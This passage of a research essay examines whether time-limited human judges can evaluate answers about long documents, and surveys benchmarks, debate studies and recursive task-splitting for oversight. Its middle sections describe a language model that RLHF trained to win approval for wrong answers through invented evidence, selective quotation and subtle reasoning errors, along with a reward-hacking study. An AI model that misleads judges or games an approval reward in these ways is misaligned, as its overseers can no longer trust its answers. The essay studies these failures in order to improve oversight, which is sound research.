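The share of a document that reviewers had time to read did not predict their accuracy. They did better with 96,000 words of a novel than with 14,000 words of an academic text. Across the whole dataset, they scored 47.2% on documents under 32,000 words, 59.1% on those from 32,000 to 128,000 words, and 53.7% on longer ones. The tasks differ between these groups, so the higher scores on longer documents don't mean that length made the questions easier. If length lowered accuracy, the effect was small compared with the differences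 between tasks.

Whether a reviewer can turn the question into a search seems to matter more. One example question about past chats is how long the user has lived in an apartment in Shinjuku, and searching for "Shinjuku" should find most of what the reviewer needs. To put four events in order, a reviewer can search for each one and compare the page numbers. Searching doesn't help in the same way with a question about how one paper's method improves on another's, because the reviewer has to understand both methods. Specialist knowledge probably matters too, though the question writers were told to keep the need for it to a minimum.

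Some of these figures come from very few questions. The 40% for financial reports is six right answers out of 15, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way. The 22% for several academic texts is 11 out of 50, roughly what blind guessing would produce.

Reviewers also spent little time on the tasks they did worst on. For questions about several academic texts, the median review took 6.1 minutes, but only 22% of the answers were right. So reviewers must have answered at least 28% of the questions wrongly within about six minutes, long before they could choose "I don't know". Either they thought they had found the answer or they had stopped looking for it. They earned 25 yuan per review however long it took, so working quickly paid more per hour, although under the rules anyone who guessed could lose their pay.

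One result suggests that persistence helped. A question counts as hard only if the reviewer failed to solve it within ten minutes, yet reviewers got 25.1% of the 311 hard questions right. If Bai and colleagues applied the definition as they describe it, reviewers solved about 78 questions, or 16% of the whole dataset, after the ten-minute mark. But these reviewers chose to continue, perhaps because they felt they were close, and those who stopped might have gained much less from more time.

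LongBench v2 can't show how much the time limit lowered human scores, because nobody answered the questions after reading the documents in full. Bai and colleagues checked 70 of the answers against evidence supplied by the question writers and found 68 completely correct. This shows that the answers are sound, but the checkers didn't have to find the evidence themselves, so an untimed reader might score 90% on these questions or 70%.

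OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the original evaluation, scored 57.7%, four points more than the reviewers. It dates from September 2024, so this result doesn't show how people compare with the much stronger models released since.

### Two minutes with 24 documents

People need hardly any time to do at least one long-text task. For *Ref-Long*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) cut essays by the investor Paul Graham into 100 documents of about 1,000 tokens each. They inserted five sentences into each document saying that a little penguin had counted some number of stars, and the number varied between sentences. The task was to list every document, out of a set of 24, that contained a particular number.

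Two PhD students each did 50 such tasks. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to balance accuracy and efficiency. The students averaged 124 seconds per task and produced exactly the right list 92% of the time. Guessing would almost never produce the right list, so the score needs no correction for chance. GPT-4o got the list exactly right on 14% of the same tasks.

The 24 documents come to about 18,000 words, and a person could read less than 3% of that in 124 seconds. The students must have searched for the penguin or scanned the page for a star symbol. The documents also repeated. Fifty tasks with 24 documents each, drawn from a pool of 100, would use every document about 12 times, so by the end the students may have remembered where some of the numbers were.

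The task did not require following Paul Graham's argument in any of the essays. A LongBench v2 reviewer with a 14,000-word academic text had less to read than someone given the essays and took more than three times as long, but was right only half the time. Whether two minutes or 15 is a severe limit for a long text depends on whether a person can recognise the answer at a glance.

The students still made mistakes, but not the same ones. Both had the right list on 42 of the 50 tasks. If the 92% is the average of their two scores, then exactly one of them was right on each of the other eight, so between them they found every answer.

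## Do timed judges catch a model trained to win approval?

In the debate experiments, writers earned a bonus when timed judges accepted their wrong answers. Developers can give a language model a similar incentive without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings of a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. If the raters have too little time to check, a wrong answer that looks right is rated as highly as a correct one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model in roughly this way on QuALITY and gave people three minutes to judge each of its answers.

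### Three ways to score the same answer

One question in the study is whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The right answer is robots. Suppose a model answers "an alien race" and quotes the story in support. Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for such an answer. Its correctness is zero because it differs from the gold label. Its human approval depends on whether a person with limited time accepts it. Its training reward comes from an automatic substitute for that person, usually a second model trained to predict people's ratings, because asking people about every answer during training would cost too much.

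Training directly raises only the training reward, and sometimes the model achieves this in a way that would fool nobody. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that scored well on an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries. It is more worrying if a reward model trained to stand in for human judges also reproduces their mistakes, because an answer that exploits those mistakes may mislead people too. Testing whether it does requires human judges and questions with known answers.

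### Three minutes with the model's argument

The researchers started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They first trained it to imitate 531 examples of answers and arguments from the debates collected by Michael and colleagues. Each question had two options, the gold label and the most tempting wrong answer, and the model had to choose one and argue for it.

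They then applied reinforcement learning with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY stories, from Khan and colleagues' study. Those people had no time limit, but they couldn't see the story. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type their own prompts and say which of two models gave the better reply.

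The judges were native English speakers recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The researchers hired 45 people and kept 35 after a practice round of ten arguments, dropping those whose accuracy was too low, especially those who agreed with the model blindly. The remaining judges were therefore probably harder to fool than the average recruit.

For each of 250 questions, judges saw the two options, the model's answer and argument, and the whole passage. No judge evaluated the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. Judges earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 otherwise. They chose among five levels of confidence, and any level above 50% counted as approving the model's answer.

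In three minutes, a person can read 720 words, or 18% of an average QuALITY text. Reading one published argument of about 160 words takes 40 seconds, which leaves time for about 14% of the text. Unlike the judges in the single-turn debate study, these judges used the full three minutes on average, so they might have used more time if allowed.

### More approval, more mistakes

The table compares the model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accept as right.

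| Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of QuALITY arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |

The model gained approval, but its correctness barely changed. Error rates rose for 71% of the judges with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one (p = 0.003 for both), so a few gullible judges can't explain the result.

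The false positive rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so that a change in the questions isn't mistaken for a change in the judges. This leaves about 100 questions for each reward model. Assuming one judge per answer, the margin of error on a 24-point rise is about 13 points either way. The same initial model has a different false positive rate in each row (41.0% and 46.7%) because each row uses a different set of questions.

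Judges also became more confident in their mistakes after the model was trained, approving more of its wrong answers with 100% confidence. Wen and colleagues advise against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities, because the way they paid judges discouraged them from choosing 50%.

In a second experiment, ten students judged solutions to programming problems, with ten minutes for each program. The model was rewarded in training when its program passed two very simple tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly relied on simple tests of their own. The false positive rate also rose here, from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though the students had no long text to read and could run the programs.

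### Worse than tossing a coin

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. A judge who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time, and so would one who approved every answer, approximately, because the model was right roughly half the time.

To see how judges can do worse than that, split the error rate into its two parts:

error rate = share of answers that are wrong × false positive rate + share that are right × rate at which judges reject right answers

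Judges had an error rate of 58.5% and a false positive rate of 65.1%. With half the answers right, this means they rejected about 52% of the right answers. The table gives the corresponding estimate for each condition.

| Source of the training reward | Version of the model | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of QuALITY arguments | Before | 41% | 55% |
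| Judgments of QuALITY arguments | After | 65% | 48% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | Before | 47% | 65% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | After | 70% | 74% |

Before training, judges approved right answers more often than wrong ones by 14 to 18 percentage points. After the model was trained with the general reward, they could hardly tell the two apart, and after training with the task-specific reward, they approved wrong answers more often. These estimates are rough. They imply that approval rose by 8.5 and 16 points under the two rewards, more than the study reports, probably because the false positive rate was measured on only some of the questions.

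The 58.5% error rate is less certain than it would be with a random sample of 250 questions. The researchers first drew 200 questions, half that both versions answered correctly and half that both answered incorrectly. They later added 50 on which the versions differed, and reweighted the answers to represent the whole dataset. If the two versions disagreed on 40% of all questions, each of those 50 answers would count 2.7 times as much as one of the other 200. The margin of error would then be about seven points either way, so the low end of the range would be only just above 50%.

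The study counts judges who said they were unsure as disagreeing with the model, so they are scored as wrong when the model is right and as right when it is wrong. These effects cancel out if judges were equally unsure about right and wrong answers. If they were unsure more often about right answers, some of the 58.5% reflects doubt instead of deception.

Comparing these judges directly with unaided timed readers may be misleading. The judges' error rate of 58.5% is an accuracy of 41.5%, or −0.17 after correction for guessing between two options. In the single-turn debate study, people who had only the story and 90 seconds scored 62.5%, or 0.25 after correction, on questions where the wrong option had tempted untimed readers. Taken at face value, judges with twice as much time and a model's argument did much worse than people with only the story.

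But the two groups were different people answering different questions, and the gap existed before any reinforcement learning. With the initial model's arguments, judges in the task-specific condition were right 57.1% of the time, a corrected score of 0.14. Either a single unreliable argument is already harmful, or these questions were harder. The study had no group that answered the same questions in three minutes without an argument, which would be needed to tell which explanation is right. It does show that the same judges made more mistakes when the arguments came from the trained model than when they came from the initial one.

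### How the wrong answers got through

The judges explained their verdicts in writing, and Wen and colleagues compared these explanations with the arguments. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the initial model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer it was defending. The evidence it invented after training was more convincing. One judge wrote "Agree!" and said that the statement and statistics in the argument showed the answer was correct.

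The model also quoted selectively. On the Belphin question, both versions defended the wrong answer with passages presented as quotations from the story. A judge rejected the initial model's quotation because it did not show that the Belphins weren't robots, but the trained model's quotations convinced a judge that the answer was right.

The trained model also improved in ways unrelated to evidence. It defended the same answer throughout, whereas the initial model sometimes started by defending one option and finished by supporting the other, which exposed the error. The trained model's reasoning errors were also subtler. In one case it argued that some academic journals use a particular kind of open access because they let authors pay to make an article free to read. The conclusion doesn't follow, but a judge thought the logic was reasonable.

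A judge can expose an invented quotation in seconds by searching the passage for it. Noticing that a genuine quotation leaves out the important part of the story is harder in three minutes, because the judge has to find evidence the model did not mention.

### The model had not read the story either

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model could rarely have worked out the right answer. Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens is already less than an average QuALITY text, but the code cut the input to 482 tokens, or roughly 360 words. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the questions. It answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full text, so it was a reasonable judge of this.

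The reward models scored each argument from the question, the options and the argument itself, without the story. Their scores could therefore reflect how convincing an answer sounded but not whether the story supported it. Wen and colleagues list the training inputs in an appendix but don't mention that the story was left out.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the story. The starting model the researchers had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions. A model that always answers B will be right about half the time if the right answers are evenly divided between A and B. Training such a model can improve only its argument for B.

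The paper presents its training as standard practice, unlike studies that set out to produce a misleading model. Chandna and colleagues argue that no competent developer would want to train a model on questions it cannot answer. They report that the paper's researchers defend the missing information as deliberate, because real judges don't have time to check long articles and the judges in Khan and colleagues' study hadn't seen the story either. But the judges in that study, unlike the reward models, had software to verify quotations and, in many cases, an opposing debater.

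### What happened when the story was put back

Chandna and colleagues also repeated the training, this time giving both the model and the general reward model the full story. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and made the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to just over 70%, from a starting point they report as 49% in one place and 36% in another. With the original set-up, accuracy had fallen slightly while the reward rose.

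Their control experiment does not support their conclusion that the missing story was entirely responsible for the original pattern. When they kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model or prompts had therefore already removed the decline. The control does show that the story was needed for accuracy to improve.

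Chandna and colleagues say training has gone wrong only if the reward rises while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues were also concerned about approval rising while accuracy stays the same. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more convincing would be harmful only by the second standard.

The replication used no human judges and did not cover the task-specific reward, which produced the 58.5% error rate. So nobody has measured how often timed judges accept wrong answers from the corrected model. That model is right about 70% of the time, so judges would see fewer wrong answers, but those answers could be just as convincing.

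The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about timed judges much less. Those judges had the whole passage, and the arguments they read were persuasive, whatever made them so. The study is reasonable evidence that three minutes is too little to catch a fluent argument for a wrong answer. But the model usually had no way to determine the correct answer, so it was not concealing it.

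The original study gives some evidence that the reward was to blame. The researchers also trained a model directly on correctness and had people judge its answers to 160 of the 250 questions. The false positive rate rose far less than with the other rewards. However, this training didn't improve the arguments, and judges often said they were unsure. Since an unsure verdict on a wrong answer counts as a success, the smaller rise doesn't mean judges had become good at spotting mistakes.

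### Would more time or more help protect a judge?

Nobody appears to have shown the same answers to judges with more than three minutes. Wen and colleagues had no untimed group, and they leave the effect of more or less capable judges to future work. In QuALITY, individual readers with no time limit chose a wrong option about 9% of the time. The false positive rate at three minutes was 65% to 70%. Without a time limit, it might be as low as about 9% if the model's arguments didn't influence people who had read the story, and it would be higher if they did.

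Such a test would take relatively little human time. For each reward model, there were about 200 answers to the questions that both versions got wrong. At 16 minutes for an average text, reading the story afresh for every answer would take about 53 hours, roughly a third of the 150 hours people spent on the original study.

Evidence may help judges more than the model's opinion does. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI assistant, on cases where the model was not very confident. Showing them only the evidence, along with search results, was the one form of help that improved accuracy when the assistant was right (from 71.3% to 79.3%) and did not reduce it when the assistant was wrong. A timed judge might also do better with passages from the story and no argument, which fits the gains from extracts in the single-turn debate study. However, the fact-checking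 assistant had not learned to choose evidence that wins approval.

Telling people to consider both sides may not be enough. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants had to consider an AI system's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. The paper concludes that it is hard to usefully help people who know that a system is usually but not always right.

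Another option is to change the training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the model was rewarded for convincing the judge, its reward kept rising but its accuracy eventually fell. In a second version, the same model also played a critic, which received more reward the less the judge believed the solution. The judge then remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

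The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The researchers had to cap criticisms at 150 words, which a person could read in less than 40 seconds. A timed judge would therefore have time to read one, but the experiment used no human judges, and rebuttals did not help the people in the two-turn debate study.

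## Which part of reading fails under time pressure, and would splitting the text help?

A timed reader can answer wrongly for several reasons, and the answer alone doesn't show which one applies. The reader may never have found the relevant lines, may have found one but missed another several pages away that changes its meaning, or may have had everything needed on the screen and misunderstood it. If recursive decomposition gives each part of a story to a different person, it should help most with the first problem, because someone reads every line. It should help less with the other two, because no one is well placed to connect distant lines or to see what a passage means in context.

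QuALITY has questions that seem to call for each skill. "What does Captain Hannah use as an organic processor?" has an obvious search term, and the passage it leads to may be enough to answer the question. For "Which word least describes McGill?", the reader has to check four descriptions against what McGill does in the story. "What is ironic about Earth's customer service policy?" also has a search term, but a reader who finds the policy still has to recognize the irony.

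### How much of the story a question needs

In untimed validation, Pang and colleagues asked readers how much of the text each question required. The table shows how the ratings were distributed.

| Text needed to answer | HARD questions | EASY questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only a sentence or two | 18.7% | 26.1% |
| A long paragraph or two | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| At least a third of the text | 26.1% | 21.7% |

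The difference in the last row is only 4.4 points. We would expect a large difference if timed readers had failed mainly because the information was scattered across the story.

However, the ratings are very noisy. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance. The median alpha for these ratings was 0.12, so readers disagreed 88% as much as they would have by rating at random. For the answers themselves, alpha was 0.71. With so much noise, the real difference between HARD and EASY questions could be considerably larger. Some readers may also have counted only the lines that contain the answer, while others counted everything one has to read to recognise those lines.

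The ratings for EASY questions suggest that raters sometimes overestimated how much of the text was needed. A third of an average text is 1,300 words, which takes more than five minutes to read. Yet most timed readers answered these questions correctly in 45 seconds. Some guessed or picked up clues from the answer options, but others probably needed much less text than the raters thought.

HARD and EASY questions are also similar in type. About half of the questions in each common type are HARD, including 52% of "what" questions, 50% of "why" questions and 49% of "where" questions. The share is 60% for questions such as "how many" and "how long", but there are only 126 of them, and with ten types one may stand out by chance.

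The question word is a poor guide to the skill a question tests, since "what" can ask for an object or for the moral of the story. Pang and colleagues therefore sorted 500 questions by the reasoning they seemed to need. About 30% of the HARD questions and 25% of the EASY ones needed interpretation, a difference well within the margin of error. Questions that ask which option does *not* fit were more often HARD (13 HARD, 6 EASY), as were questions about relationships between characters (12 HARD, 7 EASY). Both kinds plausibly require several passages, but the counts are very small. The researchers also sorted the questions without reading the full stories, so they had to guess what some of them required.

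### Giving a model the right lines

Another way to isolate the problem of finding the relevant lines is to find them for the reader. Pang and colleagues did this with language models, most of which could take in only a few hundred words at a time. A program scored every sentence in the story by its similarity to the question, kept the best matches up to 300 words, and put them back in story order. In a second version, the program scored the sentences against the correct answer instead. No real reader could do this, but it shows how a model performs when its search is nearly ideal.

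The best score rose to 78.3%, still 15 points below the 93.5% that people reached. Pang and colleagues conclude that finding excerpts is not enough and that the questions require reasoning over the whole passage. The results for two of the models show why it is hard to draw conclusions from the 78.3%. RACE is a set of school exam questions about passages of about 320 words, which a program does not need to shorten as much.

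| Model and training data | Sentences chosen with the question | Sentences chosen with the answer | The same, HARD questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, QuALITY | 40.0% | 78.3% | 77.7% |
| DeBERTaV3-large, QuALITY | 45.1% | 77.8% | 75.1% |
| RoBERTa-base, RACE | 44.1% | 53.4% | 47.9% |
| DeBERTaV3-large, RACE | 53.5% | 57.5% | 49.6% |

The models trained on QuALITY gained more than 30 points, while those trained only on RACE gained 4 and 9. A likely reason is that the chosen sentences give the answer away. The program picked them because they resembled the correct option, so a model can score well by choosing the option most similar to them, without understanding the sentences or the options. Only a model trained on extracts chosen this way has the opportunity to learn this shortcut.

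The scores on HARD questions support this explanation. The 78.3% model scored almost as high on HARD questions as on the whole set, which would be odd if it were reading the extracts and reasoning about them. The same model trained on RACE scored 5.5 points lower on HARD questions.

Pang and colleagues trained four models only on RACE and tested them with both kinds of extract. Using the answer to choose the sentences raised accuracy by 3 to 13 points across these models and three ways of scoring sentences. That is probably a better estimate of how much ideal search would have helped a model of that period, and it is close to the 4 to 10 points that timed judges gained from extracts in the single-turn debate study.

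The remaining gap to human accuracy has several possible causes. Answering the questions may have required more than 300 words of context, and a weak model may have misread the words it had. The program may also have missed the important lines, because a correct answer need not repeat the story's wording. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the story gets 26.6% of the questions right, barely better than guessing.

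### How far poor search explains the failures

Timed readers search well when there is something to search for, as they did on the catch questions, where they got 83.8% right. They got 48.2% of the writers' questions right, so either there was no good search term or the lines they found were not enough to answer the question.

The debate judges' results give a rough lower estimate of how much poor search matters. Extracts of relevant lines from both sides raised the judges' chance-corrected score from 0.34 to 0.46, which closed about a fifth of the gap between them and single untimed readers in QuALITY, who scored 0.88. Search probably matters more than that, since half of the extracts supported a wrong answer and the judges used less than a minute on average.

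In about 74% of the context ratings for HARD questions, raters judged that a long paragraph or two was enough, and a person can read 160 words in 40 seconds. This suggests that a reader who went straight to the right place might have had time to read what was needed for up to three-quarters of HARD questions. The rest would need several minutes even with perfect search.

Poor search could account for between a fifth and three-quarters of the accuracy lost to the time limit. The range is wide because the lower figure comes from a different set of questions and the upper one from ratings on which people barely agreed. Poor interpretation by itself is unlikely to explain most of the loss, since people who had read the whole story got 89.1% of HARD questions right by majority vote. But those readers had the context needed to recognize a remark as ironic or a gesture as unkind, and a timed reader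 who finds the same line lacks it.

Giving timed readers only the lines that untimed readers considered sufficient would help show which part of reading fails. If their accuracy rose to about 90%, their main problem was finding the relevant lines. If they still chose wrong answers to questions about a single passage, they were misinterpreting it.

### Splitting a story into 32 parts

Splitting the text removes the need to search, at least in principle. Suppose 32 people each receive the question and about 160 words of a 5,000-word story. Each reads their part in 40 seconds and writes a 20-word report. Four more people each read eight of these reports, also 160 words in total, and combine them into a new 20-word report. A final person reads the four combined reports and answers the question.

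That makes 32 + 4 + 1 = 37 tasks. At 40 seconds each, they take 1,480 seconds, or about 25 minutes. If everyone at the same level works at once, the answer is ready after three rounds, or two minutes. One person could read the whole story in 21 minutes, so splitting shortens each person's task, and perhaps the wait for an answer, but doesn't reduce the total work.

The 25-minute figure is also too low, because reading 160 words takes the whole 40 seconds and leaves no time to write. At 25 words a minute, writing a 20-word report would take another 48 seconds, so the 37 tasks would take about 54 minutes.

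The reports also lose information. The final person sees 80 words instead of 5,000, and the people who decide what to drop don't know what the other parts contain. In the story about Dennis, the space patrol captain, one person might see only a letter from his girlfriend. Whether the letter belongs in that person's 20-word report depends on events in somebody else's part.

Suppose that each report keeps a needed fact with probability 0.9. The fact has to survive the first report and the combined report, so it reaches the final person with probability

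0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

If the answer depends on two facts from separate branches and losses are independent, both facts arrive with probability 0.81² = 0.66. With four such facts, the probability that all arrive is 0.43. To deliver both facts in the two-fact case 90% of the time, each report would have to keep a needed fact with probability 0.974.

For a question that depends on one fact, 0.81 is very good compared with what a timed reader achieves alone. The advantage shrinks as the answer depends on more parts of the text, though a single person with 40 seconds does badly on such questions too. The 0.9 figure may not be realistic for every kind of question. A person can easily recognise a machine's name when the question is about that machine, but might recognise a faint sign of resentment much less often if it matters only because five other parts contain similar signs.

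### A novel in 200 pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, built a much larger tree to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut each book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each piece, then summarised 10 to 13 of those summaries together, and continued until one summary covered the book. At each step, it also saw as many summaries of earlier parts as would fit, for context.

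People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries it had produced. They compared each summary only with the text the model was given, which was either a piece of the book or a set of shorter summaries. Reading a piece took 2.5 minutes, and writing a summary took another four. Reading an entire book took over 12 hours and summarising it took more than an hour, which was over 50 times as long as a single small task.

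Splitting the book saved people time only because the model could do most of these tasks, leaving people to do a sample. If people had written every summary by hand, the 200 pieces alone would have taken about 22 hours, compared with about 13 for one person to read and summarise the whole book.

To evaluate the model's summaries, Wu and colleagues had people read 40 whole books, all popular titles published in 2020 that the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human summaries. They often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency.

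Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any individual step. A judge who sees only the input to one step can't tell that the input is already wrong, so a summary can be faithful to its input and still misdescribe the book. Judges also agreed with each other less when the summaries they were working from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues considered letting people refer back to the original text when the inputs seemed confused, but decided against it because of the models' limited capacity and the extra complexity.

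Some mistakes came from a lack of context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a request for "her hand in marriage". More time with the passage alone would not have resolved the ambiguity. Wu and colleagues also point to mystery novels, where a detail can become important much later, and to small signs of love or resentment that are too minor for any chapter summary but together form a major theme.

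The researchers also tested whether the summaries could answer questions about books and film scripts. A separate question-answering model did better with the summaries from one level below the top than with the final summary, so the last round of shortening had removed useful information. In a small trial, they gave the summarising model the question at every step. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the resulting summaries, compared with 10 from ordinary summaries. Knowing the question helped the model decide what to keep, but it had to regenerate the whole tree of summaries for every question, and most questions still couldn't be answered correctly.

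### People who see only a part

Ought (2018), a research organisation that studied how to divide difficult thinking into small tasks, had people do all the tasks. It held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the seven sessions, they worked on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one task at a time and could answer it or write subquestions for others. Most sessions had a time limit of 90 seconds per task.

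Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, about 12 times as long. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought believed participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time, and called the method neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

The tree of 37 tasks adds only about a fifth to the time one person needs to read the story, but more than doubles it once writing is included. Ought's sessions added much more time, probably because participants had to invent the subquestions, work out what others meant by theirs, and wait for answers. A fixed plan avoids this work, but it can't adapt when an early report shows that the question depends on something unexpected.

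Ought also came to doubt the time limit. A limit of ninety seconds forced people to divide the work, but it made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought grew more optimistic about limiting how much text a person could read and write for each task, for example to 400 characters. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge has to say what a music critic thinks of an album. The judge can read at most 650 characters and gets help from experts who have read the whole review.

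*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) gives the fullest results, from a similar experiment with film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. In the most detailed version of the argument, the expert supported the claim with several subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert chose quotations to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

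Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. In the table, the first two rows cover 51 claims, and the last covers the 49 that had enough judgments for every step. After seeing the data, Ought chose the rules for combining judgments separately for each row, aiming to accept as many true claims as possible while accepting few false ones.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
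|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Dividing the argument into steps therefore helped people recognise some false claims, but they rejected more than half of the true ones, partly because every step had to pass. Arguments with subclaims had 4.2 steps on average. If judges accepted each sound step with probability 0.9, they would accept every step of a true claim only about 64% of the time.

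The results also depended heavily on the rule. Under a less strict rule that Ought used to study mistakes, judges accepted nine of the 25 false claims. Different people often gave very different estimates for the same step. The extra level of subclaims made no clear difference, although judges of the main claim could read more text than judges who saw only quotations.

Many of the mistakes involved evidence that didn't fit into a short quotation. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Details elsewhere in the review, including that one of them was a college graduate, showed that they were older, but the opposing expert couldn't fit this evidence into the 200 characters they could quote. A true claim could fail in the same way. One reviewer never said outright that a film was good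 but conveyed it through a paragraph of sympathetic description in which no single sentence was convincing.

These reviews are about 5,000 characters long and take roughly four minutes to read. Connecting distant evidence was already hard at that length, and experts chose claims that they expected a small argument to support. It would presumably be harder in a QuALITY story nearly five times as long. Ought stopped running experiments of this kind at the end of 2019 and turned to forecasting software.

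### Models that split the text themselves

Later systems used models for every part of the work. MemWalker (2023), ReadAgent (2024) and RAPTOR (2024), all tested on QuALITY, store short summaries of parts of a text and use them to decide which parts matter to a question. Unlike the novel summariser, they can go back to the original wording, so a detail missing from a summary is not necessarily lost. Newer models can read a whole QuALITY story at once, so these systems are now mainly of historical interest for texts of that length.

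Splitting still helps with much longer texts. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps the text outside the model, in a programming environment. The model at first receives only basic information, such as the text's length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send pieces, with instructions, to further copies of a model. The results go into storage, and the main model receives only a short extract, so its working space doesn't fill up.

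The table shows some results with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the pieces. In the "search only" column, the model could write code but not send pieces to other copies. In the last column, a copy could split its piece again, up to three levels deep. The last row gives a score that combines completeness and precision, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

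| What the answer depends on | GPT-5 given the text directly | Search only | One level of splitting | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few of 1,000 documents | 0 (too long) | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| A few files of computer code | 24.0 (some too long) | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Nearly every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

When the answer was in a few places, most of the improvement came from search, and splitting added little. When the answer depended on nearly every line, splitting raised the score from 36 to 56, and further levels of splitting helped most where the model had to compare every line with every other. GPT-5 did poorly on the texts in the last two rows even though they fitted into its context window. The third row has only 50 questions and the fourth only 20, but the difference in the last row is too large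 to be luck.

The computer-code questions come from LongBench v2, where human reviewers scored 44% after a median of 6.4 minutes. The system scored higher, though it could open every file and had no equivalent time limit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that repeatedly summarises what the model has read so far, which risks discarding details needed later. It scored 70.5% on the 1,000 documents, about 20 points less than the system that kept the originals. But a much smaller model wrote the summaries, so poor summaries may explain part of the gap.

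*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) makes a more general case for splitting by proving that every problem a computer can solve has a recursive decomposition. By calling itself, a model with working space S(n) for a problem of size n can solve any problem that takes up to exp(O(S(n))) steps, whereas a model that keeps everything in one context may need a context of that exponential length. The proof shows what is possible in principle, but not how a person would find the right way to split a question about a story, or what happens when one report in ten leaves out a needed fact.

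The tasks in the recursive experiments are also unusually well suited to splitting. A program can label each line separately and count the labels, because the meaning of one line hardly depends on the others. The request for the heroine's hand is different, because the person given that passage would have to realize they needed other information and ask for it.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

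No one appears to have compared timed readers who had the task split up for them with timed readers who worked alone on the same questions. Ought's 2018 sessions come closest, with most tasks limited to 90 seconds, but they used short exam passages and had no group working alone under the same limit. The people who trained a model to summarise novels saw only parts of a book but had no strict time limit.

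A useful experiment would give one group 40 seconds with the story to answer HARD questions. Another group would have 40 seconds with the combined reports of people who had each read one part. Since the reports take many people's time, a fair comparison also needs a third group, in which 37 people search the story separately for 40 seconds each and then vote. If splitting helps only because more people are involved, the third group should do as well as the second.

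A single reader would still be hard for the organised group to beat. In the 25 minutes that the 37 tasks take, one person can read a 5,000-word story and have time left to think, and individual untimed readers got 91.2% of QuALITY questions right. An experiment with stories of this length could show whether splitting works, but not whether it is worth the trouble. Testing that would require a text too long for one person to read in the time available, like the median LongBench v2 document of 54,000 words.

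## When is a timed reader a sound baseline for oversight?

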